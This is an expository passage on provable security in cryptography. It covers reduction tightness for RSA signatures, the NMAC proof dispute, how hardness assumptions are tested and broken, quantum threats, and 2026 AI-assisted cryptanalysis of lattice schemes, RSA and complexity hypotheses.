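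This lets the reduction use the forger's trick from the previous section of picking the signature 5 first and cubing it to get 26. An ordinary forger would then need to find a document that hashes to 26, but the reduction can set the document's hash to 26.

Bellare and Rogaway (1996), in *The Exact Security of Digital Signatures*, give the proof in quantitative form. The reduction takes *N* and a number *y* as input and must find the cube root of *y*.

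1. It gives *N* to the forger as the public key. It also picks a random position *j* between 1 and *q*, where *q* is the number of hash values it may have to supply.
2. When the forger asks for the *i*-th hash value, the reduction picks a random *r*ᵢ and answers with *r*ᵢ³ modulo *N*. The exception is the *j*-th query, which it answers with *y*.
3. When the forger asks for a signature on the *i*-th message, the reduction returns *r*ᵢ. If the forger wants the *j*-th message signed, the reduction gives up.
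4. If the forger produces a signature *s* on the *j*-th message, then *s*³ = *y* modulo *N*, so the reduction outputs *s*.

Take *N* = 33 and *y* = 17. When the forger asks for the hash of "pay Ann 10", the reduction picks 5 and answers 26, the remainder when 5³ is divided by 33. If the forger then asks for a signature on that message, the reduction returns 5, which passes the check. When the forger asks for the hash of "pay Bob 1000", the reduction answers 17. To forge a signature on this message, the forger must find 8, since 8³ is 512, which leaves 17 on division by 33. That signature is the cube root the reduction was looking for.

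The forger cannot tell which answer contains *y*. Cubing modulo *N* only rearranges the possible numbers, so the cube of a random number is itself random, and *y* was random from the start. The forger therefore behaves as it would against a real signer, and the message it eventually forges is the *j*-th with probability at least 1/*q*. If the forger succeeds with probability ε, the reduction finds the cube root with probability ε′ of at least ε/*q*. Rearranged, this gives

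ε ≤ (*q*_hash + *q*_sig + 1) · ε′,

where *q*_hash and *q*_sig are the numbers of hash queries and signature requests. The extra terms allow for a forger that requests or forges a signature without asking for the hash first.

### What a random oracle leaves out

No one can choose the values of a real hash function in this way, because anyone can compute them independently. The proof therefore covers forgers that use the hash function only by submitting inputs and reading outputs, not forgers that exploit the internal structure of a particular hash function. Bellare and Rogaway acknowledged in 1993 that a real hash function has a short description and so cannot be random. They described replacing the oracle with one as a heuristic step, which they trusted because it had worked so far.

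They also required the scheme to be independent of the hash function, because it is easy to design an artificial scheme that is insecure with one particular function. Other cryptographers later built schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function. These schemes are contrived, because each one tests for evidence that the function is real and reveals its secret if it finds any.

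Koblitz and Menezes argue in *The random oracle model* that there is no evidence that schemes whose proofs need a random oracle are weaker in practice. They give examples of designers who avoided random oracles and introduced weaknesses that the original schemes didn't have. This supports using the model for ordinary schemes, although the argument relies on experience with the attacks found so far. The model also has to account for what the attacker's computer can do. A quantum computer could query a hash function on a superposition of many inputs, and a proof that fills in a table one query at a time doesn't automatically cover that.

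### Planting the problem in many answers

The FDH reduction usually fails because it puts *y* in only one hash answer, and the forger usually forges a signature on a different message. Coron's *On the Exact Security of Full Domain Hash* (2000) made the reduction fail less often without changing the scheme. For each hash query, his reduction picks a fresh random *r* and returns *r*³, as before, with probability *p*, or *y* · *r*³ with probability 1 − *p*.

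The reduction can sign any message whose hash is *r*³. If a message's hash is *y* · *r*³, the reduction can't sign it, but a forgery on it solves the problem, because the signature must be *r* times the cube root of *y*. In the toy example, *y* = 17 and *r* = 5 give the hash value 13. The only valid signature on 13 is 7, and dividing 7 by 5 modulo 33 gives 8, the cube root of 17.

For the reduction to succeed, all the messages the forger asks it to sign must be ones it can sign, and the forgery must be on one it can't. A successful forger therefore gives it the cube root with probability at least

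*p*^(*q*_sig) · (1 − *p*).

This is largest when 1 − *p* is 1/(*q*_sig + 1). If the forger requests 2³⁰ signatures, about a billion, the reduction should put *y* into about one answer in a billion. It then fulfils all the signature requests about 37 per cent of the time, and the forgery contains *y* about one time in a billion. The total loss is a factor of about 2.718 · *q*_sig, which no longer depends on the number of hash queries.

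This is a practical gain because a signer can refuse to sign more than 2³⁰ messages with one key, but only the forger's resources limit how many hashes it can compute on its own machines.

Bellare and Rogaway's proof works for any function of the same kind as RSA, but Coron's relies on the fact that multiplying two numbers also multiplies their cube roots. Bleichenbacher's attack on encrypted web traffic exploited the same property. Dodis and Reyzin noted in *On the Power of Claw-Free Permutations* (2002) that schemes such as FDH seem to have much better concrete security with special functions like RSA than with general ones. Zanella Béguelin, Grégoire and colleagues have since produced computer-checked versions of both FDH proofs in *Formally Certifying the Security of Digital Signature Schemes*.

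### How much security a proof guarantees

Koblitz and Menezes measure the loss in a reduction by its *tightness gap*. If the attacker runs for time *T* and succeeds with probability ε, and the reduction solves the hard problem in time *T*′ with probability ε′, the gap is

*T*′ε / (*T*ε′).

The ratio *T*/ε is roughly the work an attacker needs for one success. The proof guarantees that an attack takes at least the work needed for the hard problem divided by the gap. The ElGamal reduction has a gap of about 2, which lowers the guaranteed security by one bit.

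The table shows what each proof guarantees for FDH against an attacker who makes 2⁶⁰ hash queries and 2³⁰ signature requests, the figures that Bellare and Rogaway used. It covers two cases: when no algorithm with the reduction's running time inverts RSA with probability above 2⁻⁶¹, and when inverting RSA takes 2¹²⁸ steps per success. The table leaves out the reductions' extra running time, which is one RSA computation per query, so *T*′ equals *T*.

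| Proof for FDH | Tightness gap | Highest chance of forgery, if ε′ ≤ 2⁻⁶¹ | Work per forgery, if RSA takes 2¹²⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellare and Rogaway | 2⁶⁰ | 1/2 | 2⁶⁸ |
| Coron | about 2³¹ | about 1 in 790 million | about 2⁹⁷ |

A guarantee that a forger succeeds at most half the time is nearly worthless. The 2⁶⁸ figure is also weak, because a forger that makes 2⁶⁰ hash queries has already done 2⁶⁰ steps of work.

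A user who wants a better guarantee can choose a larger modulus, but this makes signing slower. Bellare and Rogaway instead changed the scheme. In their Probabilistic Signature Scheme (PSS), the signer attaches a fresh random string, called a seed, to the message before hashing it. The reduction can then put *y* into every hash answer the forger requests. It can still sign, because it picks a seed that the forger hasn't asked about and sets the hash value for that seed itself. The chance of forgery is then at most

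ε′ + 3(*q*_hash + *q*_sig)² · (2^(−*k*₀) + 2^(−*k*₁)),

where *k*₀ is the length of the seed in bits and *k*₁ is the length of an intermediate hash value. By their estimate, FDH needed a modulus of 3,447 bits to get the guarantee that PSS had with 1,024 bits, then a recommended size. The larger modulus makes signing roughly 38 times slower if the time grows with the cube of the length.

The added term can also be significant. Bellare and Rogaway suggest 128 bits for both lengths as an illustration. With 2⁶⁰ hash queries, the term is then about 2.3 per cent, far more than 2⁻⁶¹. With 256 bits for both, it falls below 10⁻⁴⁰.

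A large gap doesn't mean that an attack exists. Bellare and Rogaway doubted that anyone could prove FDH secure with almost no loss, and nobody knew whether the loss reflected a real weakness. Coron's proof then improved the guarantee by a factor of about 400 million for the same scheme, so at least that much of the original gap came from the earlier proof.

In other cases the gap reflects a real attack. A *message authentication code* is a short tag that the sender computes from a message and a shared key, so that the receiver can check where the message came from. A standard reduction shows that a code that is secure for one user is also secure for *n* users, with a gap of *n*. Koblitz and Menezes describe an attack that gains the full factor of *n*. The attacker gets every user's tag on the same message, then tries keys one at a time, comparing the tag each key produces with all *n* tags.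 With a million users and 128-bit keys, she can expect to find somebody's key after about 2¹⁰⁸ attempts instead of 2¹²⁸.

MQDSS is a signature scheme that was submitted to an American competition for standards that resist quantum computers. Its designers had an asymptotic reduction, which didn't justify any particular key size, so they chose the sizes based on the best known attacks on the underlying problem. In August 2019, Kales and Zaverucha published a way to forge a signature in about 2⁹⁵ operations. The designers had claimed it would take 2¹²⁸. The attack didn't contradict the reduction, because it still took exponential time.

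### A guarantee that covers no attacker

The Blum-Blum-Shub generator stretches a short secret number into a long string of bits that should look random. It repeatedly squares the number modulo *n* and outputs the last bit or bits of each result. With *n* = 33 and a starting value of 4, the squares are 16, 25, 31 and 4, so the last bits are 0, 1, 1 and 0. A reduction turns any efficient method of distinguishing the output from random bits into an efficient method of factoring *n*.

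Outputting more bits per squaring makes the generator faster but gives an attacker more information. An asymptotic theorem allows the number of bits to grow in proportion to log log *n* but doesn't give the constant of proportionality. Some authors took this to mean that a 768-bit modulus allows 9 bits per squaring, because the base-2 logarithm of 768 is about 9.6.

Koblitz and Menezes put these values into the two best concrete versions of the theorem. One guaranteed security only against attackers whose running time was below a huge negative number. The other set the limit at 2 raised to a large negative power, a tiny fraction of one step. No algorithm is that fast, so neither version ruled out any attack. The generator might still have been secure with these settings, but the proof gave no reason to think so.

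### The dispute over NMAC

Simple arithmetic revealed the gap in the Blum-Blum-Shub case. A dispute over NMAC, a message authentication code, was harder to settle because it concerned which algorithms count as attackers. HMAC, a variant of NMAC, is one of the most widely used such codes and protects TLS connections.

NMAC uses a *compression function* *f*, which takes a key of *c* bits and a block of the message and returns *c* bits. The sender applies *f* to the first block with a secret key, uses the result as the key for the second block, and continues to the end of the message. The sender then applies *f* once more, with a second secret key, to produce the tag. At the time, most users took *f* from the hash functions MD5, where *c* is 128, or SHA-1, where *c* is 160.

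The original 1996 proof assumed that attackers could not find two messages with the same hash even when part of the input was secret. Attacks on MD5 and SHA-1 refuted that assumption, although they didn't break NMAC or HMAC. *New Proofs for NMAC and HMAC* (Bellare, 2006) restored the guarantee with a proof that assumes only that *f* is a *pseudorandom function*, meaning that someone who can query *f* under a secret key cannot efficiently tell it from a random function.

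The main danger in NMAC is that two messages produce the same result before the final step, since they then get the same tag. An attacker who makes *q* queries has about *q*²/2 pairs of messages that could match. Bellare showed that the chance of a match is at most about *q*²*m*δ, where *m* is the length of the messages in blocks and δ is the advantage of a certain algorithm against *f*. This omits a small term that doesn't affect the comparison. The bound guarantees nothing once *q*²*m*δ reaches 1.

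The algorithm against *f* needs two messages that are likely to match. It could get them by running the attacker on NMAC, but that would take as long as the attacker does. Bellare's proof used a faster method called coin-fixing. Some pair of messages has the highest chance of matching, so there is an algorithm with this pair written into its code. It only has to hash the messages, which takes about *m* steps.

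Bellare assumed that the best attack on *f* is to try keys. This succeeds in *m* steps with probability about *m*/2ᶜ. Substituting this for δ gives a guarantee that lasts for about 2^(*c*/2)/*m* queries. For messages of up to 2²⁰ blocks, that is 2⁴⁴ queries with MD5 and 2⁶⁰ with SHA-1.

In *Another look at HMAC*, Koblitz and Menezes (2013) objected to this last step. The algorithm with the best pair in its code exists mathematically, but nobody knows a feasible way to find the pair. If the proof may use such non-constructible algorithms, the assumption about *f* must hold against them too, and some of them do much better than trying keys.

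For example, some message block makes the fifth bit of *f*'s output equal to 1 for the largest number of keys. An algorithm with that block in its code queries it once and guesses that it is dealing with *f* if the fifth bit is 1. Even if *f* behaves like a random function, chance will make the split between 0s and 1s slightly uneven, which gives the algorithm an advantage of around 2^(−*c*/2). With MD5 this is about 2⁻⁶⁴ for a single query, compared with 2⁻¹²⁸ for testing a single key. Finding the block would take an impossible amount of computation, but the definition counts only the running time of the finished algorithm.

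If δ is 2^(−*c*/2), the guarantee holds for up to 2^(*c*/4)/√*m* queries. For the same messages, that is 2²² queries (about four million) with MD5 and 2³⁰ with SHA-1. Koblitz and Menezes considered these figures optimistic, because better non-constructible attacks on *f* might exist, and thought that level of security had little practical value.

*The HMAC brawl* (Bernstein, 2012) records how other cryptographers reacted when Koblitz and Menezes posted their paper in February 2012, describing a "fundamental flaw" in Bellare's proof. Bellare objected strongly to the word "flaw". The cryptographer Yehuda Lindell wrote that the proof contained no error and that the critics seemed unfamiliar with the non-uniform model, in which such algorithms are legitimate. In March, Koblitz and Menezes changed "flaw" to a defect "from a practice-oriented standpoint".

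Bellare replied, in an email that Koblitz and Menezes quote, that any framework with concrete numbers is inherently non-uniform and that people had understood this from the start. The concrete definition takes the maximum advantage over all algorithms that run within the time limit, whether or not anyone can find them. Many theorists also think a proof in the non-uniform model is stronger, because it rules out more attackers.

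Koblitz and Menezes answer that such a proof also requires a stronger assumption, so neither kind of theorem implies the other. This seems right, and it affects how much evidence supports the guarantee. Years of failed attacks on a function are some evidence that nobody can construct a good attack, but much weaker evidence that no good attack exists, since there could be one that nobody is able to find.

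The theorem was correct, but the estimate Bellare drew from it was mistaken. In the 2014 version of his paper, Bellare accepts that his conjecture about *f* was too optimistic for a proof of this kind and credits Koblitz and Menezes with pointing this out. He now bases his estimate on the version of the reduction that runs the attacker to get the two messages. This version takes longer, so the guarantee holds for only about 2^(*c*/3)/*m*^(1/3) queries, but anyone who had the attacker could actually run it. The table compares the figures for messages of 2²⁰ blocks.

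| Basis for the figure | Queries with MD5 | Queries with SHA-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bellare's estimate of 2006 | 2⁴⁴ | 2⁶⁰ |
| The same theorem with non-constructible attacks counted | 2²² | 2³⁰ |
| Bellare's black-box reduction | 2³⁶ | about 2⁴⁷ |
| Best known attack on NMAC | 2⁵⁴ | 2⁷⁰ |

Koblitz and Menezes also made a mistake. They claimed a better bound for NMAC, but Pietrzak (2013), in *A Closer Look at HMAC*, gave an attack that contradicted it. Gaži, Pietrzak and Rybár (2014), in *The Exact PRF-Security of NMAC and HMAC*, then gave a simpler proof that uses only constructible algorithms. They showed that its bound is close to the best possible by building a pseudorandom function for which an attack on NMAC nearly reaches the bound. They also note that when Bellare's paper appeared, few cryptographers knew how powerful non-constructible attacks could be, and that many other papers contained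 similar overestimates.

The dominant term in their bound is *mq* times the advantage of an attacker on *f* that may make *q* queries. Suppose that trying keys is the best attack on *f* that anyone can construct, and that the attacker on NMAC does about *mq* steps of computing, enough to hash its own queries. The guarantee then holds for up to roughly 2^(*c*/2)/*m* queries. This gives the 2⁴⁴ and 2⁶⁰ that Bellare originally published, which now depend only on an assumption about attacks that somebody could carry out.

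## Why hardness assumptions are believed, and how they fall

A reduction's guarantee is only as good as its hardness assumption, and cryptographers believe these assumptions because capable people have tried to refute them and failed. That evidence is much stronger for some problems than for others.

### What makes an assumption worth having

The cryptographer Moni Naor argued in 2003 that an assumption should be *falsifiable*, meaning that anyone able to refute it could show this by winning a public contest. The contest needs efficient ways to generate random challenges and check answers. The assumption that factoring is hard meets this standard. A challenger multiplies two large random primes and publishes the product, and anyone can check an answer by multiplying the factors.

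Some assumptions fail the test. In the previous section's toy group, the powers of 2 modulo 23, suppose an algorithm receives 2 and 2³ = 8 without being told the exponent 3. It has to output a pair of numbers whose second number is the cube of the first. One way is to raise both inputs to the same power. Their fourth powers, for example, are 16 and 2, and 16³ leaves remainder 2 when divided by 23. The *knowledge-of-exponent assumption*, which Ivan Damgård introduced in 1991, is that any efficient algorithm that produces such pairs "knows" the power it used, meaning that a second efficient algorithm could extract it. To refute this, a critic would have to produce an algorithm and prove that no extractor works on it, which no contest can establish. Decades without a refutation are therefore weaker evidence for this assumption than for the hardness of factoring.

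Falsifiability isn't enough, because "this scheme is secure" is usually falsifiable too, and a reduction from that assumption would prove nothing. Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Kalai warned, in a passage that Koblitz and Menezes quote, that cryptographers could end up assuming that the scheme itself is secure.

Koblitz and Menezes explain why assumptions tailored to one scheme also tend to go untested. A researcher who finds a fast algorithm for an unusual problem may not have broken the scheme, since the proof shows only that an attack on the scheme would solve the problem. The designers can then publish a new proof from a slightly different assumption, and the researcher has wasted her time. Koblitz and Menezes conclude that researchers will work hardest on a problem if solving it is equivalent to breaking the scheme.

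The assumption behind ElGamal encryption satisfies both this advice and Goldwasser and Kalai's warning, though the two seem to conflict. Anyone who can tell a Diffie-Hellman mask from a random number can break ElGamal by dividing the masked message by each candidate message and testing whether the result is a mask or a random number. The assumption is therefore equivalent to the scheme's security against eavesdroppers. But one can state it without mentioning messages or ciphertexts, and many other protocols depend on it, so people have reasons to attack it even if they don't care about ElGamal.

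Public challenges give cryptographers another reason to believe hardness assumptions. In 1977 the inventors of RSA offered $100 for the factors of a 129-digit number, and about 600 volunteers found them in 1994. RSA Laboratories later published a longer list of numbers to factor. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) records two new factorings in September 2026. To factor the larger number, which has 896 bits, Stephen Weis of Anthropic had the company's model Claude adapt existing software to graphics processors (GPUs). The factoring took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026).

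Such results let outsiders estimate how much work larger keys would take. The best publicly known factoring method is the number field sieve. By the usual formula for its running time, ignoring lower-order terms, a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one, or about 900 GPU-years, and a 2048-bit number takes about 35 billion times as much as the 896-bit one, or about a trillion GPU-years. The formula depended on unproved assumptions until November 2026, when Google published AI-written papers that proved the sieve's running time without them. According to BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026), these papers were a likely source of rumours that someone had broken RSA, although they contained no faster algorithm.

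Cryptographers also defend natural problems with a *win-win argument*. Either the problem is hard and the scheme is secure, or someone finds a fast algorithm, which is an important mathematical result. The mathematics behind an attack has sometimes proved useful. In 1993 Menezes, Okamoto and Vanstone used functions called pairings to attack cryptography on certain elliptic curves. In 2000 Antoine Joux used pairings to let three parties agree on a key after each had sent a single message, and a branch of cryptography followed. But the users of a broken scheme still lose their secrets, and mathematicians learn nothing if the person who finds the algorithm doesn't publish it.

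### Assumptions that failed

The table gives some failures since 2001. Koblitz and Menezes describe the first three.

| Problem assumed to be hard | Introduced | Attack published | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving a special family of quadratic equations | 2012 | 2014 | Private keys with a claimed strength of 80 bits recovered in 5 and 30 minutes |
| Co-approximate common divisors | 2014 | 2015 | Keys meant to have 128-bit strength recovered in seconds |
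| Graded Diffie-Hellman, in four versions | 2013–2015 | 2015–2016 | All four versions false |
| ROS | 2001 | 2020–2021 | Efficient algorithm, given enough signing sessions |
| Isogenies with published point images (SIKE) | 2011 | 2022 | Smallest standard version broken in about an hour on one processor core |

Trying 2⁸⁰ keys at a trillion guesses a second would take about 38,000 years. The designers of the quadratic-equation scheme had based their figure on the attacks they knew about, and Albrecht and colleagues found a much better attack.

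Graded Diffie-Hellman was an assumption about *multilinear maps*. In ElGamal, two people share the mask *g*ˣʸ. A multilinear map would extend this to more people by combining *k* published powers of *g* into a single number whose hidden exponent is the product of their exponents. Then *k* + 1 people could agree on a key after each had published one value. Each person would combine the other *k* values and raise the result to her own secret exponent. An outsider has all *k* + 1 values but can combine only *k* of them with the map.

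Garg, Gentry and Halevi proposed the first approximate construction of multilinear maps in 2013. Other cryptographers quickly used them to design protocols for many tasks, including *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which scrambles a program so that it still runs but hides how it works. The designers of the maps had to assume that an outsider could not tell the shared key from a random value. Within three years, cryptanalysts had refuted this assumption for all four proposed versions and broken some of the obfuscation schemes.

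The ROS problem went unbroken for far longer, even though the attack on it is simple. It arose from *blind signatures*, in which a signer approves a message without seeing it. A bank could use them to issue electronic coins that it cannot trace. Claus Schnorr showed in 2001 that if ROS is hard and certain other assumptions hold, a customer who withdraws ℓ coins cannot produce ℓ + 1 valid ones. In ROS, a forger must find ℓ numbers modulo a prime *p* that satisfy ℓ + 1 linear equations. He chooses the coefficients of each equation, but a hash of those coefficients fixes the right-hand side. Because there is one more equation than there are unknowns, a solution normally exists only by luck.

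David Wagner found a faster method in 2002, though not an efficient one. Benhamouda, Lepoint and colleagues posted an efficient algorithm in 2020 and published it in 2021. It works as follows with *p* = 7 and three unknowns, *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃:

1. The forger puts only one unknown in each of the first three equations. For *c*₁ he can use the coefficients (1, 0, 0) or (2, 0, 0). These have different hashes, so they give two possible values for *c*₁, say 2 and 5. In the same way he gets 1 and 4 for *c*₂, and 6 and 3 for *c*₃.
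2. For the fourth equation he chooses the left-hand side 5*c*₁ + 3*c*₂ + *c*₃. Modulo 7, switching *c*₁ from 2 to 5 adds 1 to this sum, switching *c*₂ from 1 to 4 adds 2, and switching *c*₃ from 6 to 3 adds 4.
3. He looks up the hash of (5, 3, 1), which is, say, 3. With the first value of each unknown the sum is 5, so he needs to add 5, because 5 + 5 leaves remainder 3. Since 5 = 1 + 4, he switches *c*₁ and *c*₃.

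The result is *c*₁ = 5, *c*₂ = 1 and *c*₃ = 3, which satisfies all four equations. The steps 1, 2 and 4 are the place values of a binary number, so the forger can reach any hash value. With a 256-bit prime, he needs 256 signing sessions open at once and gets 257 signatures. The calculation takes about 500 hashes and some arithmetic.

Anyone who knew modular arithmetic could have followed this attack in 2001. The most likely reason it took so long to find is that few people were looking, since ROS mattered only to designers of certain signature schemes. This is what one would expect from Koblitz and Menezes's argument about incentives.

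SIKE, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers, had much more scrutiny. It relied on *isogenies*, which are maps between elliptic curves, and used a method that David Jao and Luca De Feo had proposed in 2011. Microsoft offered $50,000 for breaking a deliberately small version. On 5 July 2022 the American standards institute NIST kept SIKE in its competition for another round. On 30 July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted an attack that broke the small version within minutes.

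Finding a secret isogeny between two given curves still seems to be hard. But SIKE's users also had to publish what their secret isogeny did to certain points, so that both parties could compute the same key. SIKE therefore needed a stronger assumption than the hardness of the general problem. Christophe Petit showed in 2017 that the extra information helped an attacker against some unusual versions of the scheme. Castryck and Decru later recovered SIKE's secret from this information, using a theorem Ernst Kani published in 1997. The attack also led to a win-win gain, since cryptographers now use the same mathematics to build signature schemes.

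These cases suggest that an assumption's age is a poor guide to its strength unless one also knows how hard people have tried to refute it. Mathematicians worked on factoring long before anyone used it in cryptography, and since the 1970s people have offered prizes for it and built careers on it, and intelligence agencies have taken an interest. Factoring methods have improved, but so far users have been able to respond with longer keys. For a new problem, the first good idea may cut the time an attack takes from thousands of years to minutes. The value of a long record of failed attacks as evidence also depends on who the attackers were and what machines they had.

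### Attackers with quantum computers

In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently. His algorithm looks for a *period*, the number of steps after which the powers of some number start to repeat. Modulo 33, the powers of 5 are

5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20, 1

and then repeat, so the period is 10. Half of that is 5, and 5⁵ leaves remainder 23. Since 23² leaves remainder 1, the product of 23 − 1 and 23 + 1 is a multiple of 33. Neither number is itself a multiple of 33, so each must share a factor with it. The number 22 shares the factor 11, and 24 shares the factor 3. For some starting numbers this last step fails, and one tries another.

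An ordinary computer can do every step here quickly except find the period, which may have hundreds of digits. A quantum computer can prepare a superposition of a huge range of exponents and compute the corresponding powers in one pass. Measuring immediately would give only one random power, so Shor's algorithm applies a quantum Fourier transform before measuring, which makes most of the possible results cancel. The measurement then probably gives a number from which an ordinary computer can work out the period.

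The same method recovers exponents in Diffie-Hellman and on elliptic curves. One machine would defeat RSA, ElGamal and nearly all the other public-key cryptography in use before the 2020s, even though people had thought of factoring and Diffie-Hellman as separate assumptions. Reductions such as the one for ElGamal would remain correct but guarantee nothing against such a machine. Shared-key ciphers would suffer much less. A quantum method that Lov Grover published in 1996 searches 2¹²⁸ keys in about 2⁶⁴ steps, so doubling the key length restores the original margin.

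Estimates of the size of quantum computer needed to break RSA have fallen quickly. In 2012 Austin Fowler and colleagues estimated that breaking a 2048-bit key would take about a billion qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits). In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå reduced this to 20 million qubits running for eight hours. In May 2025 Gidney estimated fewer than a million, running for less than a week. He kept the 2019 hardware assumptions, so the reduction came entirely from better algorithms and error correction. A designer who tracks only progress in quantum hardware will therefore underestimate the threat. As of December 2026, quantum computers were still years away from use outside research laboratories, according to experts cited by Matishak and Martin.

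In August 2024, NIST published its first standards for *post-quantum cryptography*, schemes that run on ordinary computers and should withstand quantum attacks. The main ones rely on *lattices*, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. A typical lattice problem is *learning with errors*, where the task is to recover a secret from linear equations whose right-hand sides are all slightly wrong. Without the errors, the elimination method taught in school would solve the equations.

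Users have adopted the new encryption faster than the new signatures. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, notes that most web browsers and servers support ML-KEM, the NIST standard for agreeing on keys, and that Signal and iMessage use it. The signature standards are less common. Adopting encryption first makes sense because attackers already store traffic to decrypt later, whereas a forged signature is useless once everyone has stopped accepting the old scheme. An American executive order of June 2026 has the same priorities, with deadlines for the most important government systems of 2030 for key agreement and 2031 for signatures, and the whole migration due by 2035 (Matishak and Martin).

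### AI cryptanalysis

Until 2026, all the evidence for hardness assumptions came from failed attempts by human mathematicians, and the software they wrote, to break them. That year, AI models began to test these assumptions too.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One improved on earlier attacks against versions of AES, the most widely used shared-key cipher, with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher. The other seriously weakened HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST was evaluating. Birch (2026) says in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and that the model worked largely by itself for about 60 hours. The model found a symmetry that roughly halved the effective key strength. For the smallest test version, the work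 needed to recover a key fell from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The computing cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme.

In November 2026 Google DeepMind reported results on RSA itself. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, explains that the company's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found more efficient ways to forge signatures with 1024-bit keys and to factor those keys. Keys of 2048 bits or more remained secure. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports that one forgery takes four billion queries and mentions a 3.5-fold saving in computing cost. That saving matters for 1024-bit keys, which were already close to the limit of what a well-funded attacker could factor. It would make no practical difference to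 the trillion GPU-years estimated above for a 2048-bit key.

Attacks like these can also increase confidence in the schemes that survive them. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thinks AI cryptanalysis has arrived at the ideal time, because the world is just now choosing its new hard problems. He adds the condition that AI doesn't undermine all of them.

AI models have also refuted assumptions without threatening any scheme in use. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* concerns puzzles with *n* switches and a set of rules. Each rule names positions for three switches, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that any algorithm's worst-case running time must also grow exponentially with *n*, though perhaps more slowly than 2ⁿ. 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, traces it to Russell Impagliazzo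 and Ramamohan Paturi in 1999. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted it, and the company checked the result with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Impagliazzo and Paturi joined the team that reviewed the refutation, and Impagliazzo called the first version they received completely unreadable.

Ten years earlier, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that nobody could be completely confident in several of the stronger assumptions of this kind, including a strong form of this hypothesis. He added that computer scientists probably wouldn't disprove them in the near future. The refutation also disproves the strong form.

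In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the new algorithm tries every setting on any puzzle with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and rules, a number far larger than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe. A concrete claim about a puzzle with 300 switches is therefore as plausible as before, although an asymptotic claim that depended on ETH has lost its support.

Anthropic's work on lattices, released on 30 November 2026, raised the same issue for schemes already in use. The company had shared it two weeks earlier with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers. NIST's standards use *structured* lattices, in which a few numbers determine the whole grid, because this makes keys much shorter. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that a quantum computer could exploit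 the structure. For a fixed number *k* of components, each of size *n*, the attack takes

*n*^(O(log *n*))

steps. This grows much more slowly than the exponential cost that cryptographers had expected.

The formula hides constants, which are enormous here. If the exponent were exactly log₂ *n*, then *n* = 256, the size used in ML-KEM, would give only 2⁶⁴ steps. CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest version of ML-KEM, vastly more than the best earlier attacks need. ML-KEM also reaches its higher security levels by increasing *k* and keeping *n* at 256, so the asymptotic result doesn't describe how the standard grows.

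CIRG expects others to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed at practical sizes. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum schemes, since a quantum computer could break the old ones with far less effort. It also recommends *hybrids*, which combine schemes that rely on different problems so that an attacker must break them all, and systems whose parts users can replace quickly. Anthropic reported no faster attack on any mainstream lattice scheme with an ordinary computer, and none on unstructured lattices even with a quantum one. CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure.

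### What the proof of VP ≠ VNP gives cryptography

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The proofs concern two ways of computing a number from a square table. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the *determinant* is *ad* − *bc* and the *permanent* is *ad* + *bc*. Larger tables have many more terms, but there is a shortcut for the determinant. The new result is that the permanent has no comparable shortcut for algorithms that only add and multiply. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives Anthropic's lower bound for an *n* × *n* table as

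2^(Ω((log *n*)^(4/3)))

operations, and notes that OpenAI's exponent was 5/4 instead of 4/3.

This theorem is a rare unconditional statement about every algorithm of a certain kind, but it doesn't provide a secure cipher. An attacker's computer can also compare numbers, branch and work on individual bits, and Fortnow warns in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that algorithms restricted to adding and multiplying could be much weaker. The theorem doesn't even imply the corresponding statement about ordinary circuits, let alone P ≠ NP.

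The bound is also small by cryptographic standards. If the hidden constant is 1, it equals *n* raised to the cube root of log₂ *n*, which exceeds *n*¹⁰ only when *n* is above 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Like P ≠ NP, the bound also concerns only the hardest cases, which is not enough for a cipher.

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow wrote *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) for Computational Complexity. He believes P ≠ NP and doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by a person or a machine. Aaronson had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent after the Exponential Time Hypothesis fell, then raised it to 96 after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. These small changes seem right, since neither result bears directly on whether P = NP.

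### Breaks that stay secret

A record of failed attacks is misleading if successful attackers stay silent. Douglas Wikström's *Anomalous Look at Provable Security* (2019) shows that an attacker can do further damage by revealing only part of a break. The question had practical importance for Wikström because election authorities in four countries had used his provably secure software for mixing votes.

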